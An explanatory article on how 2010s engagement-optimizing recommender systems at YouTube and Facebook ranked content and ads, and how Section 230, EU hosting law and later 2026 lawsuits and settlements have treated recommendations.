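# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as the largely unregulated optimizers of the 2010s

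## How feeds and ad systems of the 2010s chose what to show

In the 2010s, software chose a growing part of what people read and watched online, picking a handful of items for each person out of millions. Facebook's News Feed is the best-known case. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal company documents, that Facebook had nearly three billion users, who spent most of their time on the service in the feed. The company earned nearly all of its $86 billion in yearly revenue by selling its users' attention to advertisers. YouTube says its recommendations lead to more viewing than channel subscriptions or searches do.

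One common claim about this software is that the law mostly did not regulate its goal before 2020. Another, from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people actually want, is that feeds are the clearest real example of a machine with the wrong goal. Both claims depend on what the goal was and how the software pursued it. The usual phrase, "the algorithm maximizes engagement", is roughly right but leaves out much of this detail.

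### The basic terms

A *recommender system* is software that selects a few items from a very large number and orders them for a particular person. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Stray, Halevy and colleagues list social media, news aggregators, streaming services, online shops and ad targeting among its uses. They distinguish it from search, where the user types a query and results vary much less from person to person.

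*Engagement* is user behaviour that a platform records in normal use, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. An *objective* is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximize. Their goals for a recommender, such as users finding their time on it worthwhile, are hard to measure, so the objective is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable substitute. An objective is *misaligned* when pursuing it produces results that the people it should serve do not want.

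Clickbait illustrates all of these terms. Early recommenders often showed people the items they were most likely to click, which favoured attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content's quality. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls this one of the earliest recognized examples of a misaligned recommender. Clicks were a plausible proxy, since people do tend to click on things that interest them. But clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks", according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff.

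Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system that filtered posts on the Usenet discussion boards, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix's early recommender used star ratings. But people would not rate everything they read or watched, according to Partnership on AI. Clicks and purchases required no extra effort, and by the mid-2000s Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories.

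### From millions of items to one screen

Each time a person opened a typical feed of the 2010s, it gathered candidate items, predicted the person's reactions to each, combined the predictions into a score, and filtered or adjusted the result.

The first step, candidate generation, is needed because running a service's best model on every item for every visit would take too much computation. On a social network, much of the pool comes from the people, groups and pages a user already follows. YouTube has no such network, so it needed a model to find candidates. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system with one neural network for generating candidates and another for ranking them. The Morning Paper's summary of the same title (2016), which quotes the paper at length, explains how the first network cut millions of videos down to hundreds.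 The network represents every video as a list of numbers. It averages the lists for the videos a person has watched, does the same for their past search terms, adds demographic and geographic information, and uses the result to compute a list of numbers for the person. The candidates are the videos whose numbers are closest to the person's.

Engineers trained this network to predict which video a person watched next, given only what came before. This worked better than predicting a randomly chosen video from the rest of the person's history, because viewing has an order. People watch a series in sequence, and they often start with a genre's most popular artists before moving on to smaller ones.

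The second step estimates what the person would do with each of the few hundred remaining items. YouTube's ranking network used hundreds of features, the most important of which described the user's past interactions with the same item and similar ones. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which draws on internal documents, reports that Facebook has said its software can take more than 10,000 "signals" into account. The output is a probability for each action the platform cares about, such as liking, sharing or commenting on the post. Engineers train these models to be accurate, so a correct prediction that nobody will comment on a post counts as a success.

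Only in the third step does a preference for some reactions over others come in. The usual ranking score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a\,p(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $a$ runs over the possible actions. $p(a\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on seeing the item, and $w_a$ is the weight, the number of points the platform assigns to that action. Actions that suggest an item is unwelcome have negative weights. The score is therefore the expected number of points from showing the item once. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the user those at the top.

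The last step removes some items and pushes others down. YouTube, for example, pays people to judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, trains a model to imitate their judgments, and demotes videos the model classifies as "borderline", meaning close to breaking its rules. YouTube says that when it began doing this in 2019, the time non-subscribers in the United States spent watching such videos through recommendations fell by 70%. Demotion can fail when a post's score is very high. Facebook demoted a suspect post by cutting its score, for instance in half. According to Merrill and Oremus, the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion, enough to stay at the top of the feed even after being halved.

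Nearly all working systems scored items one at a time, as Partnership on AI notes, so the formula itself did not account for the feed as a whole. Ten posts about the same politician could take the top ten places if each scored well alone.

### The outer loop: live tests

The weights used in the pipeline came mostly from engineers, who proposed a change, tested it on live users, and kept it if the metrics they watched went up.

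Platforms evaluate proposed changes with randomized tests, or A/B tests. The platform gives the changed version to a random sample of users, leaves a comparable sample on the old one, and compares the two groups on a few company metrics. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is the effect of the change. Repeating this across many proposals amounts to a slow search over possible designs, in which people suggest each change and usually decide whether to adopt it based on the metric. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that their ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results" (quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm*, 2017).

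The habit ran deep at Facebook too. In a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, published from the leaked files, an employee answered "probably" and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous". So many experiments had come out in favour of ranking, the employee wrote, that colleagues took its value as an article of faith. Usage dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off. (The same presentation argued that ranking made for worse friendships, by reducing the cost of a "bad" friend to almost nothing. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.)

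A metric used this way can be grounds for rejecting a change as well as approving one. In early 2020 a Facebook team led by Anna Stepanov proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already done this for civic and health content, where early tests suggested that it reduced the spread of false material. Hagey and Horwitz quote Stepanov's memo on the meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. According to the memo, he was open to testing the idea more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the company's main engagement metric at the time. The memo is unusually direct evidence that an engagement metric determined what a feed would do, in this case through an executive's decision.

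Stray, Vendrov and colleagues describe three points at which designers usually add another aim, such as reducing clickbait. Designers can add it to what the models are trained on, apply it when items are served (as with YouTube's demotions), or track it as a headline metric and favour launches that improve it. Tracking a metric affects which ranking formulas are kept without directly changing the formula.

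### YouTube: from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to generate views. In a notice to video makers that year, YouTube conceded that this had favoured videos that attracted clicks, for example with suggestive thumbnails, over videos that people kept watching. It would now favour videos that increased the total time viewers spent on the site, including time spent on videos after the next one. YouTube was unusually open about using watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, writing that more watching by viewers "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found" and also gives creators and the company more chances to earn money.

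YouTube made the switch in March 2012. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube later told Businessworld that the moment was scary because the whole company had organized itself around raising views and was now going to lower them on purpose. Views fell by almost 20% in a day, while watch time rose. YouTube announced the change to suggested videos in August, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* recounts, and then extended it to search, where it summed up the test results as "less clicking, more watching".

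Covington and Adams's work gives the fullest public account of how such an objective became mathematics. The ranking network had to predict *expected watch time*: how many seconds of viewing YouTube could expect, on average, from showing a given video to a given person once. Most showings produce no click and so no viewing at all. The engineers dealt with this through *weighted logistic regression*. Ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, learns the odds of a click, which is the number of showings with a click divided by the number without. The YouTube version counts every clicked showing as many times over as the seconds watched, and every unclicked one once. The odds it learns are therefore

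$$\text{odds}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}=\frac{E(T)}{1-k/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of showings, $k$ the number of clicks, $T_i$ the watch time after click $i$, and $E(T)=\sum_i T_i/N$ the average watch time per showing. The fraction $k/N$ is the click rate. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), which sets out this derivation, puts YouTube's click rate at around 0.01, so the denominator is close to one and the odds are close to the expected watch time itself. With invented numbers: 1,000 showings, 10 clicks and 3,000 seconds of viewing give odds of 3,000/990, or 3.03, against a true average of 3.00 seconds per showing.

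One change in how a click-prediction system weights its training examples makes it predict viewing time instead. The engineers wanted this because ranking by click rate promoted deceptive videos that people soon abandoned. They did not equate watch time with satisfaction, and wrote that they could rarely observe whether users were truly satisfied, so they modelled noisy behavioural signals instead.

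Watch time was only part of the objective, even then. The engineers described the final ranking as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression" (an impression is one showing of a video), and they kept adjusting that function based on live tests. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", with viewer surveys among the inputs. The watch-time description appeared that same year, so the best-documented objective in the field may describe a system that YouTube was already modifying. In the later version, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It has not said how much weight valued watchtime gets relative to plain watch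 time.

By the end of the decade, YouTube's system predicted several kinds of engagement and satisfaction. In *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, Elfrink (2019) discusses a ranking design that YouTube's engineers published that year and notes that people still adjusted by hand the final weights used to rank videos from those predictions. More recently, a YouTube director told PPC Land that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the aim is long-term value to the user.

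### Facebook: what a comment is worth

Facebook's formula looked more like the weighted sum above, and leaks have made some of its weights public. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (the MSI of Stepanov's memo) between friends and family. He gave users' well-being as the reason and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. According to company memos, another reason was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the service. KEYT, drawing on internal documents, reports that the company settled on the new metric quickly, in December 2017.

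Hagey and Horwitz report that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group, or strangers. Hagey and Horwitz describe this as a system for measuring success, which places it in the outer loop. Merrill and Oremus report much the same proportions inside the ranking algorithm, where an emoji reaction was worth five likes and a reply up to 30. The two accounts fit together if the company ranked by roughly the quantity on which it judged itself, as would be natural, though neither pair of reporters says the numbers were identical.

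The table illustrates how much weights like these matter, using three invented posts. The middle columns give invented probabilities that a certain user will react to each post. The last two columns give the posts' ranking scores under an invented, fairly flat set of weights and under Facebook's weights of 1, 5 and 30.

| Invented post | Like | Emoji reaction | Long comment | Score with weights 1, 1, 2 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
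|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a cousin's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.228 | 0.42 |
| B: news about a local school | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.55 |
| C: an insulting political post | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.130 | 0.89 |

The order is A, B, C under the flat weights and C, B, A under the 2018 weights. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and only two of the weights have changed. If the reactions to post C are all angry and Facebook then stops counting anger, post C loses 0.25 points and drops to 0.64. It still ranks first because most of its score comes from comments.

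Facebook gradually phased out the weight it gave to angry reactions. Each emoji reaction counted as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and other low-quality posts, and staff proposed more than once that year to count anger for less, without success. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Activity on Facebook did not change, according to one of the documents. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to Merrill and Oremus's framing of this history, since the extra weight applied to all five new emoji, including love, and a headline about "five points for anger" could lead readers to think that Facebook had singled anger out. The objection is fair, because the formula could promote anger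 without anyone preferring it, as long as some posts provoked a lot of it.

Other weights had even less to do with what a post was worth to its reader. Facebook tended to give very high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video got up to 600 times the normal weight until the company capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Before the clean-up of 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes.

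### The ad auction

Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that services funded by advertising often use separate recommenders, with separate objectives, to choose posts and ads. Choosing ads also involves a third party, the advertiser, who states a price.

When a slot comes free in somebody's feed, the ads aimed at that kind of person compete for it in an automatic auction. Each advertiser has entered a bid, the most it will pay for some action such as a click or a purchase. The platform predicts how likely this particular person is to take the action, and multiplies. On social media it commonly adds a term for quality, which goes down if, for example, people tend to hide the ad:

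$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times p(\text{action})+\text{quality}$$

The ad with the highest total wins the slot. The advertiser usually pays less than the bid, and the price depends on the competing ads. In another invented example, ad X has a bid of $4.00 per click and a predicted click rate of 0.5%, for an expected value of two cents each time it is shown. Ad Y has a bid of $1.00 and a predicted rate of 3%, for an expected value of three cents, so Y wins unless X's quality term is more than a cent higher than Y's.

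Carnegie Mellon University's *Recommender Systems II* (2019), an outline of two data-mining lectures, states the general rule without the quality term. Let $r_k$ be what the owner of the system earns if item $k$ succeeds, and $p_{ik}$ the probability that it succeeds with user $i$. The owner then prefers item $k$ to item $l$ whenever

$$\frac{r_k}{r_l}>\frac{p_{il}}{p_{ik}}$$

In the example, X bids four times as much per click as Y, but Y's ad is six times as likely to be clicked, so the system shows Y's ad. If X had bid more than six dollars, it would have won the slot, even though the user was less likely to want its ad.

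The ad system predicts $p(\text{action})$ with the same kind of model as the feed, trained on past showings labelled as clicked or not clicked. Errors cost money more directly than in the feed because the platform multiplies the prediction by a price. If the model estimates an ad's click rate at twice the true figure, that ad wins auctions it should have lost, and the slot earns less than the platform expected.

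### How far a feed is an optimizer

In the 2010s, banks ran credit-scoring models on millions of applicants, and e-mail services ran spam filters on nearly every message. These systems also learned from data and made decisions that mattered to people, but unlike feeds, hardly anyone describes them as optimizers, meaning systems that push some quantity in the world as high as it will go.

Every trained model has an objective in the technical sense, because engineers adjust it to make its prediction errors as small as they can. Having an objective therefore does not distinguish a feed from a credit model or a spam filter. A credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and its makers judge it by how closely the estimates match what borrowers later do. A spam filter is good if its labels are correct, and a message is spam or not before the filter processes it. The models that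 predict likes and comments are of the same kind. On their own, they predict engagement without maximizing it, just as a credit model predicts default without maximizing it.

Lenders and feeds use their predictions differently. A lender typically compares the estimate with a cut-off and says yes or no. A feed searches hundreds of candidates at each visit for the ones with the highest predicted reaction, and the company that owns it changes the software whenever a test shows that the change increases total reactions. Those reactions are human behaviour, and they depend on what the feed showed. Unlike a spam filter, a feed has no correct answers to be checked against, so its results can only be measured as more or less of that behaviour.

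Even so, the difference is one of degree. A lender can choose applicants by expected profit and also test a new scoring model against the old one on profit. Its system then resembles an ad auction with fewer candidates and much slower feedback. The ad auction fits the word "optimizer" better than the feed does, because a single formula in units of money decides each slot.

For feeds, the description is imprecise in several ways. One is the time span, because the standard score covers only the reactions to one item. YouTube's aim of longer viewing sessions covered a somewhat longer period, as did a Facebook term for the comments and reshares a post would collect as it passed from user to user. Neither amounts to training a system on a person's behaviour over months, which takes other methods, such as reinforcement learning. A feed could therefore rank every item perfectly by its score and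 still lose the user by the end of the year. Having many terms in the score does not really make the description less accurate, because a weighted sum of ten predictions is still a single number, and the sort still picks the largest.

Employees chose the weights and the metrics, sometimes to promote a new product, and they could overrule both. They also traded one metric against another. In Facebook's tests of August 2018, the new formula reduced time spent on the service, slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who came back each day, and the company counted that as a success. The optimizer, if there was one, was the software together with the staff who ran the tests. Unlike a ranking formula, that combination could change its own goal. A system that maximized views would never have made the switch of March 2012, which cut YouTube's views by almost a fifth in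 a day.

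## Liability law: recommending treated as publishing

A feed can open with a post that a stranger wrote and the company's software picked from hundreds of candidates. If the post leads to harm, the injured person can sue its author, who may have no money or live abroad. Whether they can also sue the company depends on how a court classifies the recommendation. The law protects services that carry other people's material, and the company gets that protection if the court treats recommending as part of publishing the stranger's post. If the court instead treats recommending as the company's own act, the company is responsible for it, as any business is for its conduct.

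In the 2010s, when someone sued over a recommendation, courts mainly applied intermediary liability law, which covers when a service is legally responsible for material its users supply.

### What Congress protected in 1996

Under Section 230 of the U.S. Communications Decency Act, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party. The Second Circuit divided this rule into three conditions in *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), the leading pre-2020 ruling on recommenders. The defendant must run an "interactive computer service", the lawsuit must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information. A company that helped create or develop the information, even in part, fails the third condition.

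Congress passed Section 230 in response to two rulings from New York. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a third party's defamatory statement. In 1995 a state court held its competitor Prodigy liable, reasoning that because Prodigy removed some offensive posts, it was the publisher of those it left up. A service was therefore safer if it did not moderate at all. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 so that moderating would no longer expose a service to this liability. They wanted services and parents to keep pornography away from children, and Cox told the House that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats". The statute also declares a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

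Personalized feeds did not exist in 1996. The closest thing to Facebook was the chatroom or message forum, which worked like a notice board. But Congress worded the law broadly, and by 2019 courts had applied it to claims of housing discrimination, negligence and securities fraud as well as defamation.

### Force v. Facebook

Between 2014 and 2016, members of Hamas, a US-designated terrorist organization, attacked five Americans in Israel and killed four of them, including a three-month-old baby. In 2016 the victims and their families sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets victims claim damages from those who assisted an attack. Facebook's rules banned Hamas, but the plaintiffs alleged that the company had left up pages the group ran openly, that Hamas had used Facebook to encourage such attacks, and that Facebook's algorithms had delivered the posts to the attackers' feeds.

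The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230 before the parties exchanged any evidence. The appeal judges therefore took the complaint's account of Facebook as true and never examined how the ranking worked. On 31 July 2019 they upheld the dismissal, two to one.

The plaintiffs argued that Facebook stopped being a publisher when it used algorithms to match posts with people. Judge Droney, writing for the majority, answered that publishers have always matched content with people, and that using software to do it made no difference. He reasoned that a website recommends an article by putting it on its homepage, and that online services had long chosen what to show by a visitor's location or language. Although Facebook's algorithms might make more and better matches than a homepage does, Droney thought it would turn the statute "upside down" to withdraw protection from publishers because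 they had become "especially adept" at publishing.

The plaintiffs also argued that Facebook had helped to "develop" Hamas's posts by directing them to interested users. The majority applied the *material contribution* test, under which a service develops content only if it contributes directly to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, had failed a similar test because it made users answer discriminatory questions by choosing from a fixed list. Facebook had not edited Hamas's posts or suggested edits. The majority held that Facebook's algorithms were "neutral" because they matched posts to users by factors that apply to any content, "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers".

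Software is neutral in the court's sense if it applies the same procedure to every subject, even if that procedure favours some kinds of posts. Facebook's 2018 weights were the same whatever a post was about, so they were neutral in this sense even though they favoured posts that started arguments. According to a footnote, Facebook could also demote material it found objectionable without losing immunity, so immunity did not depend on neutrality in every respect.

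The plaintiffs put Facebook's objective before the court, arguing that its algorithms chose whatever the company believed would make a person "use Facebook as much as possible". The majority replied that this described no more than "Facebook vigorously fulfilling its role as a publisher". The judges held that the objective had no bearing on whether Facebook was a publisher, without finding it harmless. This is about as close as an American appeals court came to ruling on an engagement objective before 2020. The plaintiffs' brief also suggested that the algorithms were "designed to radicalize", but their complaint had not alleged this and the court declined to consider it.

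### Katzmann's acquaintance

Chief Judge Katzmann's dissent on the algorithms began with a hypothetical. An acquaintance phones a published author and says he has read everything that the author and another writer have published or said online. He thinks the two would get along, and passes on her contact details, her photo and a link to her works. He calls three more times that week with more names. Katzmann wrote that you might call this man a matchmaker, but asked whether you would say he was acting as the publisher of the other writers' work.

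The majority responded in a footnote that the caller would have no immunity anyway, because he is not an interactive computer service. That is correct, but it does not answer Katzmann's question of whether introducing people to one another is publishing at all.

Katzmann based his reading on the word "the". Section 230 bars treating a service as *the* publisher of information that another party provided, but it does not protect everything a publishing company might do. A court should therefore ask whether the lawsuit blames the company for the other party's information. Katzmann thought that suggesting friends, groups and events fell outside the protection because Facebook was sending its own message, that a particular user would like this person or group, and because it was building networks of people, which goes well beyond editing. Facebook could stop introducing terrorists to one another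 without changing any posts.

His dissent is much narrower than its reputation as an attack on the algorithm suggests. If his view had prevailed, Facebook might have faced trial over its friend suggestions. But he wrote in a footnote that the algorithm placing content in a user's news feed would remain immune, as would the advertising algorithm and, as far as the complaint described it, the video recommender. He also thought terrorism claims unusual, because they concern services given to a group, whereas a claim such as defamation depends on publication itself. He devoted several pages to evidence that engagement-driven ranking spreads extreme material, but offered it as a reason for Congress to reconsider the statute. He accepted that the existing wording was broad, writing that Congress had "grabbed a bazooka to swat the *Stratton-Oakmont* fly", meaning the Prodigy ruling.

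### Dyroff and the missing duty

Three weeks later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a case about a much smaller site. Wesley Greer bought heroin from another user of Experience Project, a social network organized into discussion groups, and died of fentanyl poisoning. His mother sued the operator over features that recommended groups and notified members of new posts. According to Justia's summary of *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the judges held that the features were "content-neutral tools" for communication and that Section 230 protected them. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in May 2020.

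The mother would have lost even without Section 230, because the court held that the site owed her son no duty of care. It reasoned that "no website could function" if such a duty arose whenever a site helped its users communicate in a content-neutral way. *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, points out that a plaintiff who gets past the immunity must still prove an ordinary legal wrong, and that the judges used the same idea of neutrality to reject both parts of her case. Section 230 was therefore only one obstacle to suits over recommendations in the 2010s, and removing it would not by itself have created a duty to recommend carefully.

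### The European test: knowledge and the active role

The European Union gave the same companies formally weaker protection. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempts a hosting service from liability for illegal material that users store on it if the service does not know about the material or removes it promptly after learning of it. Section 230 has no such condition, so an American service can generally keep its immunity after someone tells it that a post is defamatory. The directive also forbids member states from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity.

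European courts therefore had to ask whether recommending something shows that a company knows about it. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company complained that sellers on eBay were infringing its trade marks. The EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the offers, for example by helping sellers optimize the presentation of their offers or by promoting them. Storing offers, setting its terms and taking a fee are not enough alone to lose the exemption.

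Read literally, that example could have covered every recommender, because every recommender promotes selected items. The court settled the point ten years later, in the joined cases *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). A music producer had sued YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the operator of a file-hosting service, over works that users had uploaded without permission. The court held that an operator loses the exemption only if it knows of specific illegal items. A platform does not acquire that knowledge merely by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search function, or recommending videos according to users' profiles or preferences.

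The 2011 and 2021 rulings can be reconciled if a company plays an active role only when someone there deals with particular items, as eBay's staff might when helping a seller. No one does this when a system scores millions of videos by formula. Oddly, on this reading, a more automated promotion is less likely to count as active. The American majority in *Force* had reached a similar result through its idea of neutrality.

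### Law that applied to feeds but not to their goals

Courts in both the United States and Europe applied liability law to recommenders, so feeds were not "unregulated" in the sense of being covered by no law. But the legal tests concerned the company's relation to a particular item: who supplied it, who made it unlawful, and, in Europe, whether the company knew. The tests did not depend on why the software had ranked the item first.

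Suppose two services carry the same posts, but one ranks them by predicted comments and the other by whether users say a week later that they were glad to have seen them. If both show someone the same unlawful post, their position under *Force* or *YouTube and Cyando* is the same, so a company would gain no legal advantage and take on no new risk by switching formulas. Most of what worries critics of engagement ranking, such as a steady supply of insulting but lawful political posts, would not raise the question of liability, because there would be no unlawful item to sue over.

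Europe's ban on general monitoring did not prevent rules on what recommender systems optimize for. A law limiting the weight of predicted comments in a ranking score, for example, would not require anyone to inspect posts.

By ending most cases in the United States at the first stage, Section 230 also kept plaintiffs from demanding internal documents. Much of the public learns what manufacturers knew about their products from documents disclosed in lawsuits. What outsiders know of Facebook's ranking weights came largely from leaks instead.

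### The appeals courts divide

In 2023 the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* without ruling on whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in 2015, had argued that YouTube recommended the group's videos. The day it decided the case, the Court also held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that very similar allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the question of immunity no longer mattered. The plaintiffs in *Force* would probably have lost under *Taamneh* as well.

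In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued over the death of her ten-year-old daughter in the "Blackout Challenge", in which people filmed themselves being choked and dared others to copy them. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge to the girl. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, departed from earlier rulings by other courts and held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were its own speech. Eight weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's curation of posts can be its own protected expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that a company could not claim this curation as its own speech in one case and disclaim it in another. The judges suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it. The ruling allowed the suit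 to continue but did not find TikTok liable.

Other appeals courts have declined to follow *Anderson*, and a survey on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, sets out the main cases. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a daughter of someone killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's recommendations had radicalized the gunman. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims. It conceded that Facebook directs racist content to receptive users "to maximize Facebook's profits", but said that the scope of the statute was "a question for Congress, not for judges". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit also refused to apply *Anderson* in *Doe 1 v. Meta*, a suit over Facebook's role in the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Two judges wrote separately that *Anderson* was right, and one urged the full court to reconsider.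 Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing by the full court and that Meta opposed it.

The same survey describes a ruling in Delaware, where Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, had sued Meta. The federal trial court, which was bound to follow *Anderson*, held that using machine learning "to predict what content will keep and attract users" was Meta's own decision and therefore its own speech. The Second Circuit had treated the pursuit of usage as ordinary publishing in *Force*, but here it helped Huckabee get past the immunity. The court considered Meta's goal only as a sign of who was speaking and did not ask whether the goal was good or careless.

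### Claims about design

A *design claim* is based on how a platform is built, not on what its users post. Plaintiffs used this approach to bring social media companies before juries in 2026.

The highest court of Massachusetts gave the most detailed judicial defence of a narrower reading of Section 230 on 10 April 2026, in *Commonwealth v. Meta*. The state alleged that Meta had built Instagram to make children use it compulsively, through constant notifications, endless scrolling, autoplay, posts that soon disappear, and unpredictable rewards like those of a slot machine. Meta replied that Section 230 covers any choice about how, when and to whom to publish. According to an account on Mondaq, the judges saw some "commonsense appeal" in this reading but unanimously rejected it. They held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it blames the company both for passing information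 on to others and for what the information contains. The state's claim did not do the second, because the alleged harm came from the features regardless of what the posts were about. The judges said the same reasoning applies to claims about "the use of algorithms in connection with publishing activities".

If other courts adopt the two-element Massachusetts test, it will change the law more than Katzmann's dissent would have. Katzmann looked at what kind of recommendation the company had made and would have left the news feed immune. Under the Massachusetts test, a plaintiff could in principle challenge how the feed is ranked, as long as the complaint did not rest on what any post said.

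That condition is harder to meet for ranking than for the other features. Autoplay works the same way whatever video comes next, but a ranking score works only by choosing some posts over others. A feed of blank posts would hold nobody's attention in any order. Meta made a version of this argument after it lost the first jury trial.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age. Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. She wrote that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider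 content, as CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports. Both companies said they would appeal. K.G.M.'s lawyers had listed recommendations among the harmful features, along with endless scrolling and notifications. Because the jury found negligence in the design as a whole, it is unclear how much the recommendations contributed.

By the middle of 2026 more than 3,300 addiction suits were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. In August the Ninth Circuit rejected Meta's attempt to stop the federal litigation before trial because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A defendant may therefore have to hand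 over documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers its defence. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that month that Meta had also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let similar claims proceed.

### New Mexico and the multistate settlement

New Mexico won much larger sums from Meta in two cases in 2026. The first concerned the sexual exploitation of young people on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety. A jury set penalties of $375 million in the spring, and a judge added $567 million in August, for a total of $942 million. The second concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about their privacy. Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal, according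 to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

The $25 billion order has little bearing on recommenders because it penalizes Meta for its own statements, which Section 230 has never protected. The Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty* argues that the case nevertheless evades the statute, because some of those statements were promises to remove hate speech and misinformation. No large platform will keep such promises perfectly, so if each failure counts as deception, the state is in effect penalizing Meta for posts it left up. This objection has some force for the statements about moderation, but much less for those about who could obtain users' data.

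The federal trial that Meta had tried to prevent opened in Oakland in August, with four states as plaintiffs, and ended in less than ten days. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). About $5.3 billion of this depends on whether rival platforms accept similar terms.

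Meta's settlement will limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend. Meta will also block most of both apps for them between midnight and six in the morning, silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes. An independent auditor will check the changes. But Meta can keep its personalized recommendations and the algorithms behind its main feeds, as Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* points out. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and parents can make it the default. The settlement therefore limits teenagers' exposure to the recommender system but lets Meta decide what the system optimizes for.

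Legislatures have tried to regulate feeds directly, as California did for minors with SB 976, and companies have invoked Section 230 against such laws too. Katzenberger and Mak report in *Meta, TikTok, Google sue to block California teen social media law* that the three companies did so in late 2026 against a newer California law, which restricts features such as infinite scrolling for users under 16.

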